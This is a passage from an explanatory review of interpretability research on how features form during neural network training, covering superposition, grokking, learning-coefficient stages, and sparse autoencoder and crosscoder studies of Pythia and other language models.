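Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction rescaled to length 1. The sum adds up how strongly each feature, including feature *i* itself, points along that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

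In a pentagon of directions with length 1, the angles from one feature to all five are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The products in the sum are the cosines of these angles: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares add up to 2.5, so

D = 1/2.5 = 2/5

Five features with 2/5 of a dimension each use up exactly the two dimensions available.

The cosines also show that features in superposition interfere with each other. When one feature is fully active, ReLU removes the two negative signals, but each neighbour on the pentagon still receives 0.31. The network learns a slightly negative bias to suppress this interference and lengthens its directions to compensate for the bias. Features in superposition are therefore not fully disentangled, since a change along one direction also changes the readings of others.

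In a larger version, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, and 2/5 for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought this neatness was probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for it, which is that regular arrangements are stable end points of gradient descent if the features fill all the available dimensions. The dimensionality formula applies to any set of directions, with or without this assumption, and researchers have since used it on Pythia language models.

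### Sudden rearrangements during training

These arrangements do not always form smoothly. Elhage and colleagues followed a network in which every feature ended up in an opposite pair. During training, the dimensionality of some features jumped, and some features swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

In another experiment, six features formed two groups of three, and the features within a group were always active together. The network had three dimensions and passed through several arrangements of the features, each matching a separate stretch of the loss curve. It first learned roughly the solution a linear network would learn, and it ended with an octahedron in which each pair of opposite corners held one feature from each group. Other runs took different routes.

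Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many such jumps. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) suggests that superposition also changes the order of learning. Without superposition, a small network learned features one after another, from most to least important, and reached only about the first 400 of 1,024. With it, the network learned all 1,024 in parallel and had a lower loss in the middle of training. Single features could still jump in this case, but it would be harder to tell when each one appeared.

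### Grokking and what happens before it

In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early but only much later begins to solve new ones. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon answered all of these correctly, but it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

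Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm of the finished network. It places each number on a circle, much like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For each possible answer *c* it then computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when *c* is correct. The *frequency* *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network adds up five frequencies, so a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on others. Removing any of the five did serious damage, while removing everything else from the output lowered the loss by 70%.

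Because Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through the checkpoints and measure how much the network relied on them. They calculated *restricted loss* by keeping only these frequencies in the output, and *excluded loss* by removing only these frequencies and measuring the loss on the training examples. A network that has merely memorised its examples should barely need these frequencies, so its excluded loss should be low.

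The two measures divide training into three phases. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training examples. From 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the circular algorithm. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the third phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, when the network removed the rest of the memorised solution, so the jump in test accuracy came at the end of a slow process.

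Nanda and colleagues also tracked how sparse the weights were when expressed as frequencies, but this measure would not have revealed the change early because it rose sharply only in the third phase. Excluded loss gave the clearest early signal, but researchers can calculate it only after training because it requires the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

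*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) confirms that features can improve while the training loss barely changes. The researchers studied 20 runs on addition modulo 31 between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they chose in advance. In every run, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share of the hidden layer's activity that depended only on the sum of the two inputs rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

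At each point they also fitted a separate output layer to the network's features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so useful features were present well before the network's own output layer made good use of them. Their training method moves the weights a fixed distance at every step, however small the gradient, so the network is more likely to keep changing while the loss is flat than it would be in ordinary training.

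He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network of 512 neurons on a version of the task with 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron began with a random mixture of all 11 and ended with only one. The frequencies in a neuron compete during training, and He and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that the winner is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. The frequency a neuron ends up with therefore depends on its random starting weights.

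Two networks can reach the same accuracy on a task using different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that transformers use for modular addition, known as Clock and Pizza. Both arrange the numbers in circles but combine them differently.

### Stages in a small language model

Researchers can define measures like excluded loss only after they work out the algorithm the trained network uses. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in training without knowing the mechanism in advance. They trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and about three million weights. At each checkpoint, they estimated the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights.

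Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is lowest when both are zero. The nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the area of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.
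- If the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, the second weight is only loosely fixed, and λ = 3/4.

A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The third case shows how λ differs from curvature. The second derivative of w₂⁴ is zero at the minimum, so w₂ would look completely free if we measured only curvature.

With millions of weights, nobody can calculate this volume directly. Hoogland and colleagues instead let the weights wander from each checkpoint in small noisy steps, with a pull back towards the start, and used the formula

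estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of examples and β controls the noise. If the weights have a lot of slack, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. The researchers plotted the estimate over training, used its plateaus to divide training into stages, and then looked for changes in the model that matched. (A *token* in the table is a word or part of a word.)

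| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone (*bigrams*) |
| 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common sequences of three or four tokens (*n-grams*) |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and complete the induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The *induction circuit* continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A previous-token head in the first layer has marked "Lovelace" as the token that came after "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in the second layer finds this mark and predicts "Lovelace". The heads that later formed the circuit began to exchange information during the second stage, before the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed.

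*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests why such circuits can appear abruptly. In its simplified model, one quantity sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and another sets how strongly the second layer attends to matches. When both are near zero, neither helps much without the other and the loss is almost flat. Once both have grown enough, the loss falls steeply and then levels off.

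The table may make the stages found by Hoogland and colleagues look more certain than they are. Runs with different random starts had similar stages, and a second model, trained on a regression task, also had stages that mostly matched changes in behaviour. But λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and the researchers estimated it throughout training. λ also fell during the third stage, as if the model were becoming simpler just as the circuit began to form, and they cannot fully explain why. Although the paper's title uses the word "drives", they leave cause and effect to later work.

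Researchers also dispute how much λ adds to simpler measures. Hoogland and colleagues found that standard measures of curvature did not show clear stage boundaries in their regression model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that near a trained network, any estimate of λ is a function of curvature plus corrections, so researchers need to compute both λ and curvature to know whether λ contributes anything. In a large language model, there is also no independently identified mechanism to check the estimate against.

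### Changing the conditions

The best causal evidence from small networks concerns the training data and *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally common features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. At first the pentagon only stretched. When the feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often stayed in the worse arrangement, so the final structure depends on the training path as well as the data.

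The networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. When a network had too few dimensions, two features that occurred together could share a single direction that represented their sum. A researcher who found that direction in a real model might mistake it for a single feature.

Elhage and colleagues also built a version with a ReLU in the narrow layer, which favors features that line up with individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron in the best networks represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active at most 4% of the time, each feature used a pair of neurons and every neuron was polysemantic. Rare features are thus enough to cause polysemantic neurons, though *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names sparsity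 penalties and noise as other sufficient causes.

The amount of training data can change what a model represents as features. In follow-up work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, the toy model represented individual training examples as features when it had few of them, and learned the real features when it had unlimited data. This resembles the change from memorizing to generalizing in grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training pairs, the delay before generalizing disappeared and training and test loss fell together.

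They also varied weight decay. With less of it, grokking took much longer, and without it or another form of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions), grokking did not happen. Their explanation is that the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise concludes that weight decay acts as a threshold for the frequencies to form.

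*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Among networks that grokked, the delay was inversely proportional to the product of the two, so halving either one roughly doubled the delay. With too much weight decay, the networks no longer generalized, and with even more, they could not fit the training examples either.

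Pracher and colleagues propose that weight decay keeps the network's outputs slightly wrong even after it gets every training answer right, and that this remaining error drives it to develop better features. The way the timing depends on learning rate and weight decay cannot confirm this explanation alone because, as they note, simple models whose features never change can show the same dependence. The stronger evidence is that periodic structure in one of their networks kept sharpening long after the network had fitted the training data.

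In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied how the induction circuit forms by changing how much particular tokens counted in the loss. They used the same three-million-weight design as Hoogland and colleagues. They first measured how each token in the training text affected the slack in each attention head, and found a pattern that linked repeated sequences to the induction circuit. Then they trained four new models at each of four settings. When the selected tokens were left out of the loss, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When those tokens counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and the models often had three of them instead of one or two.

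This is clear evidence that repeated sequences cause the circuit to form, although it is unsurprising that a model fails to learn a skill when the examples that reward it no longer count. A second experiment was a harder test. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string that would distinguish correct nesting from a simpler rule, equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so both rules fit the data perfectly. In theory, when two solutions have the same loss, training should favour the one with the lower λ, so they added strings chosen to raise λ for one rule or the other.

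They trained 100 models on each dataset and scored them on the omitted strings, where 1 means that a model always follows the nesting rule and 0 that it always counts. The average score was 0.310 with the original data. Strings meant to raise λ for nesting lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. Strings meant to raise λ for counting increased the average to 0.497, but λ instead fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. The choice of data controlled which algorithm formed, but the theory used to choose the data correctly predicted the change in λ in only one of the two cases.

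## When features appear during language-model training

To determine when a feature appeared in a real language model, researchers have to find the feature and then locate it again at earlier checkpoints. They mainly use sparse autoencoders and a variant called crosscoders.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer of a model from a few active entries in a large dictionary. The model itself does not change. An *encoder* turns the layer's activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*. A *decoder* then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

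f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + d

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *d* are adjustable constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to the summed strengths of the active features, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

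Suppose a layer has two neurons that both have an activation of 3 on many of the same inputs. With one direction per neuron, the autoencoder needs two features of strength 3, and the penalty is 6λ. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), a single feature of strength 4.24 reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 4.24λ. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder to learn directions that combine neurons that are often active together.

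The penalty includes the length ‖Dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Some versions instead fix every length at 1. Others drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features on each input.

### Finding the same feature at another checkpoint

Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on activations from step 1,000 of a model's training and a second on activations from step 2,000. Feature 7 in the first autoencoder does not correspond to feature 7 in the second, because the order of the features depends on random starting weights. The researcher could match features by direction, but a feature's direction in the model may have changed between the two steps. Some features may also have no match, since two autoencoders can learn different features even from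 the same activations, as Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. A feature found only by the second autoencoder may therefore be new to the model, or it may have been there at step 1,000 without the first autoencoder learning it.

Their method, SAE-Track, trains the autoencoders one after another and starts each from the weights of the last:

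starting weights of autoencoder k = final weights of autoencoder k − 1

Feature 7 at one checkpoint then grows out of feature 7 at the checkpoint before. This works if the activations change only a little in between. Suppose that the gradient is never longer than *G*, and that a change in the weights moves the activations by at most *L* times its own size. Then one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

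‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG

The method also takes little compute. Xu and colleagues trained the first autoencoder on 300 million tokens and each later one on 15 million or fewer. But the bound applies to a single training step, and most of their checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so it allows a change 1,000 times as large between them. A feature can also keep its number while its meaning changes, so the number alone does not prove that it is the same feature.

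A *crosscoder* avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare layers and models. To compare checkpoints, the researcher runs the same text through each checkpoint *c* and collects its activations, xᶜ. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of feature strengths:

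f = ReLU(Σ Eᶜxᶜ + b)

x̂ᶜ = Dᶜf + dᶜ

loss = Σ ‖xᶜ − x̂ᶜ‖² + λ Σ Σᵢ fᵢ‖Dᵢᶜ‖

(A Σ without a subscript sums over the checkpoints.) Feature 7 counts as the same feature throughout because a given input activates it with the same strength at every checkpoint. Its direction can change, since each checkpoint has its own column Dᵢᶜ. The length of that column, the *decoder norm*, indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the feature is not useful at step 0, a large norm there increases both parts of the loss, so training shrinks that norm towards zero.

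Suppose a crosscoder covers four checkpoints and one of its features has these decoder norms:

| Training step | 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Share of the highest norm | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1 |

On an input where the feature has strength 2, it adds a vector of length 0.16 to the reconstruction at step 512 and one of length 2.4 at step 2,000. The penalty is 2λ × (0.04 + 0.08 + 1.2 + 1.6) = 5.84λ. If the norm were 1.6 at all four checkpoints, the penalty would be 12.8λ, and the two early reconstructions would be less accurate. The feature therefore emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, and narrowing this range would require a checkpoint in between. A feature's norms can be compared across checkpoints but not with those of other features, because doubling all four norms and halving the strengths would leave the reconstructions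 and the penalty unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues add up the norms of the columns instead of joining the columns into one long vector and taking its length. This choice matters for dating features. Suppose a feature has a norm of 1.6 at one checkpoint and a superfluous norm of 0.3 at another. The superfluous norm raises the sum from 1.6 to 1.9, but it raises the joint length only to 1.63. The sum therefore penalizes the superfluous norm about ten times as much, giving the crosscoder a stronger incentive to remove it.

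### The turn near step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of each of two language models from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The crosscoders had dictionaries of up to 98,304 features. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, saved at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000. The researchers used 32 of these, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

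They first checked whether the decoder norm is a good measure of a feature's strength. For each feature and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe to predict from the checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so features with larger norms were easier to read. This supports the norm as a measure of strength, but it isn't independent evidence that the crosscoder found the right features, because the probes were trained on the crosscoder's own labels.

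Most features followed one of two patterns. *Initialization features* were present in the untrained network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Their presence at step 0 doesn't show learning, because sparse autoencoders also find features in random networks. *Emergent features* mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times afterwards. Some grew abruptly and others slowly, and a few appeared only late in training. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features were present from the start.

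Once formed, emergent features tended to last. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present at a checkpoint if its norm exceeded 0.3, and most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appears at step 1,000 has to be present at almost all of those to pass 60%.

Around step 1,000, most features also turned to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They then rotated slowly, and their directions at the end of training still clearly resembled those just after the turn.

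The turn is less dramatic than it sounds, because the measurement covers emergent features, which are weak before step 1,000 and give the crosscoder little signal from which to determine their early directions. In the 768-dimensional activation space of Pythia-160M, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, which is nearly perpendicular. The turn could therefore mean that established features rotated, or that the features had no meaningful direction yet. The slow rotation afterwards is easier to interpret because the features are strong by then.

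If most features form only around step 1,000, something else must explain why the loss falls so fast before then. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and neighbouring token pairs in ordinary text. Early in training, the predictions quickly came to match both, and the loss approached the lowest value a model can reach using these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical phase and the period after it the feature-learning phase. The three-million-parameter model of Hoogland and colleagues also learned to predict from the current token alone before it learned anything more complex. Such predictions require only the identity of the current token, which initialization features appear to provide, since those inspected by hand in a GPT-2 model carried information about single tokens. The total dimensionality of the features,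 as Elhage and colleagues define it, fell and then rose again around the transition between the two phases.

More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme that connects many contexts). The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.309 (p = 0.002), so rated complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

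In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000 of training. Induction features and features that respond to a whole context mostly appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction depends on information about previous tokens, so one would expect previous-token features to appear before induction features.

The turning point also appeared in two Pythia-160M models with different random starting weights and in a GPT-2 model from Stanford University. The results changed little with a different collection of text or with a crosscoder that used half as many checkpoints.

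### Do the features matter for the model's behaviour?

A feature could emerge without affecting the model's behavior, so Ge and colleagues tested whether the crosscoder's features affect performance on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the features with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten points between the two inputs, which reduces the error that curvature causes in a linear estimate. They then removed either the top-ranked features or all the others.

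At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen was usually enough to restore it. Random features had far less effect. The exception was a task where the model must work out who receives something, as in "Ann and Bob were at the park, and Bob handed the ball to". Removing the top features seriously damaged performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so they cannot be the whole mechanism.

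The model also replaced parts of its mechanism for subject-verb agreement as it trained. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, such as "near the desk". Three of these later features were each the most important for the task at different points in training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) focused on such changes in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They studied three models of about a billion parameters: Pythia; OLMo, which trained for much longer; and BLOOM, which trained on many languages. For each model, they looked for checkpoints where accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the pattern of activations changed sharply, and trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints. The table lists the main sets of three, identifying each checkpoint by its number of training tokens.

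| Model | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion | 33 billion | about 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |

Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so its first two checkpoints fall at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, one before and one after the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

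A decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present but not whether the model uses it for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's *indirect effect*. They started from the score

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

and defined the indirect effect as

IE = m without the feature − m with the feature

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, *m* is about −1.1. If both words have a probability of 0.4 once the feature is gone, *m* is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. A positive effect means that the feature helps. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients and then compared the checkpoints with the *relative indirect effect*:

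RelIE at checkpoint c = |IEᶜ| / Σ |IEᶜ|

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 1.1 and 0.8, they sum to 2, so the relative effects are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. The feature barely matters at the first checkpoint and matters about equally at the other two. The formula uses absolute values, so effects of 0.1, 1.1 and −0.8 give the same result, even though the feature is harmful at the last checkpoint. A researcher has to look at the original effects to tell these cases apart.

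In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but the importance of individual features kept changing. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, many were important at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, as expected if the model used the same mechanism at both, but many others were important almost exclusively at one of the two. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 128 million, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so it was most important at 4 billion. A feature for prepositions had relative effects of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points.

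OLMo showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but more abstract features kept appearing until 3 trillion, including one for plural nouns that describe jobs or skills.

In BLOOM, many early features worked for only one language, such as a detector for a sentence's main verb that responded only to English. Later features more often covered several languages. The ten most important agreement features in each language overlapped much more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was about the same. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly before it grew. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of what Hindi shared was low-level, such as detectors for punctuation.

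Bayazit and colleagues tested their measure, the relative indirect effect, by removing important features one at a time and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. For Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual damage, compared with 0.32 for the ratio of decoder norms. The gap was much smaller in many other comparisons, and in a few the decoder norm did slightly better. The relative indirect effect would be expected to do better because it estimates the same damage, but the decoder norm's low correlation is a useful warning that a feature can be strongly present at a checkpoint and contribute little to a particular task.

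Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on more inputs and to mix several meanings, so features that belong to only one checkpoint need extra care. The three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder reconstructed later checkpoints less completely. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the third, so the crosscoder may miss more of what the finished model uses.

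### Single words before concepts

Xu and colleagues used SAE-Track to follow what features respond to. They distinguish *token-level* features, which respond mainly to one token (a word or part of a word), from *concept-level* features, which respond to a group of related tokens. For example, a feature for "century" is token-level, while a feature for user authentication is concept-level because it responds both to the word "authentication" and to code such as "getRole()".

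Researchers divide feature development in Pythia-410M into three phases. In the first, token-level features are already present and most others look like noise. In the second, concept-level features form as related words begin to activate the same feature. In the third, both kinds stabilize. An individual feature may respond to the same word throughout training, switch to a different word or concept, or start as noise and develop a clear meaning. One feature for "firm" at first responded to every sense of the word, including a firm mattress and an oil firm, but by the end of training it responded only to the sense meaning a company.

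These descriptions depend on a person's reading of example texts, so Xu and colleagues also defined a numerical progress measure. For each feature, they took the 25 places in the text where it was most active at the final checkpoint. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated

progress = average similarity of the model's activations at these 25 places − average similarity at random places

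Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. If the average similarity is 0.7 for the 25 places and 0.2 for random places, progress is the difference, 0.5.

Token-level features usually scored high from the start. This is unsurprising, because even a random network gets the same input whenever the same word appears and tends to respond similarly. Concept-level features started lower, rose smoothly and then levelled off. Since the measure starts from the final features, it cannot show features that formed and later disappeared. It also requires the activations at the random places to be reasonably different from each other. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed the same way, so the measure fell close to zero for every feature.

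Many features kept changing direction after their meanings had stabilised, and their directions settled only late in training. To check whether SAE-Track created these patterns by passing features from each autoencoder to the next, Xu and colleagues ran the method backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first. They got similar curves for both the progress measure and the directions.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) also found an order from words to concepts, but without matching individual features across checkpoints. They trained separate autoencoders at six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters, sorted the features at each checkpoint by language and by what they responded to, and compared the proportions. Token-level features became more common up to the middle of training, and concept-level features after that. Features limited to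 one language also came before features that responded to the same meaning in both, much as in BLOOM. For the classification by meaning, the researchers sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand.

The two studies' findings differ at the start of training. Xu and colleagues found token-level features in the untrained network, whereas most of the earliest features that Inaba and colleagues examined responded to seemingly random fragments. Depth may partly explain this, because Xu and colleagues' main results come from layer 4 of 24, near the input, and Inaba and colleagues' come from layer 12 of 24. In an untrained network, the current word is probably easier to identify near the input, which would fit the many initialization features that Ge and colleagues found in the first two layers.

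### Gradual growth or a sudden turn?

Xu and colleagues conclude that most features form gradually, while Ge and colleagues find that most begin to form around one point in training. Both studied Pythia models, so unrelated architectures or training data can't explain the difference.

Time scale explains part of the difference. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training, and Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. A feature that grew evenly over 500 steps would look sudden on a graph of the whole run but gradual on a graph of those 500 steps. The two findings are also about different things, since features can start growing at about the same time but take very different amounts of time to finish. Ge and colleagues found both slow and abrupt growth.

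Some real jumps may also be too short to see in these checkpoints. Li and Li measured jumps in overlap around steps 18 and 80, each within a single step. The only public checkpoints from that period are at steps 16, 32, 64 and 128, so they could show that the overlap had changed but not how quickly.

The methods also treat a change in a feature's meaning differently. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per input, shared across all checkpoints. If a feature gradually comes to respond to different inputs, the crosscoder can represent this only as one feature fading and another emerging. Ge and colleagues observed a similar split among three features that responded to long repeated passages, each during a separate period of training. Each feature appeared and vanished abruptly. With larger dictionaries, the same concept split into even more features. They found this only rarely, mostly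 among features that are active very often, but in those cases an apparent birth is really a small change in an existing feature. SAE-Track tends to do the opposite, giving a feature the same number even when its meaning has changed completely.

The way SAE-Track passes its weights from one checkpoint to the next does not explain the smooth curves, because Xu and colleagues compute their progress measure from the model's own activations at each checkpoint. They use the autoencoder only to choose the 25 places.

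A feature's properties settle at different times during training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) separated two of these properties, the inputs a feature responds to and its direction, in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained independent autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matched features that were active on the same text. New features appeared about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards. They then focused on about 50 long-lasting features in each model. At step 1,000, these already responded to largely the same inputs as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones.

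To test whether the later change of direction matters, Stecher and colleagues reconstructed the final model's activations using these features' directions from step 1,000. In Pythia-160M this raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). What a feature responds to can therefore be nearly settled while its direction is still useless to the finished model. The study had only two checkpoints in the first 1,000 steps, too few to tell whether the early burst was gradual or sudden. Nearly all the damage came from features that respond to things like broken characters and fragments of text, while removing the more meaningful features together had almost no effect.

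If a feature's direction changes late in training, the feature can seem to appear much later than it did. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained one autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of its concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points, the largest rise, between steps 30,000 and 40,000. The concepts were academic subjects such as physics and law, which a model may well learn later than grammar. But an autoencoder with fixed directions also misses features that are present in other directions. It detects when the model's activations line up with the directions learned from the final checkpoint, so the fall and recovery could be due to rotation as easily as to forgetting and relearning.

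The model's answers give yet another date. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the *readout*, the last table of weights in a language model, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. The score for a token is the product *h* · *w*, where *h* is the list of final activations and *w* is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints it changes by

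change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the activations, the second from the readout, and the third from both together. A model can therefore start giving the right answer because its features improved or because its readout learned to use them.

By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Accuracy can thus lag behind the information in the model, and Bayazit and colleagues used accuracy to help choose their checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues also applied a crosscoder to the readout's weights and found that these weights changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600 in three Pythia models, close to the turn in the features. In OLMo-2-7B the change was more gradual, and its peak was not clearly distinguishable from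 chance (p = 0.12).

The turn may be related to the training schedule. All the Pythia models that Ge and colleagues studied have a learning rate that rises until step 1,430 and then falls. He, Shen and colleagues tested the schedule in models with 31 million parameters. Halving the length of the rise did not change when the typical readout feature peaked, but raising the readout's own learning rate made the peak come earlier. It came at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, at step 64 with the usual rate and at step 32 with four times the usual rate. With a higher readout learning rate, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model answered also closed sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06.

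This is direct evidence that a setting of the training procedure can change when a feature seems to appear. But it comes from one run per setting, in models where the readout holds about 42% of all the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. It also concerns the readout, whereas Ge and colleagues found the turn in the middle layers. To find the cause of that turn, researchers would have to train a larger model with several schedules, save it every few steps between about steps 500 and 2,000, and measure the strength, direction and inputs of the same features at each save.

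## What can mislead a sparse-feature reading

A claim that a feature formed at step 1,000 depends on a dictionary learned by training a separate autoencoder. Some entries reflect the untrained network or the autoencoder's random initialization, so knowing when they appeared reveals little about what the model learned.

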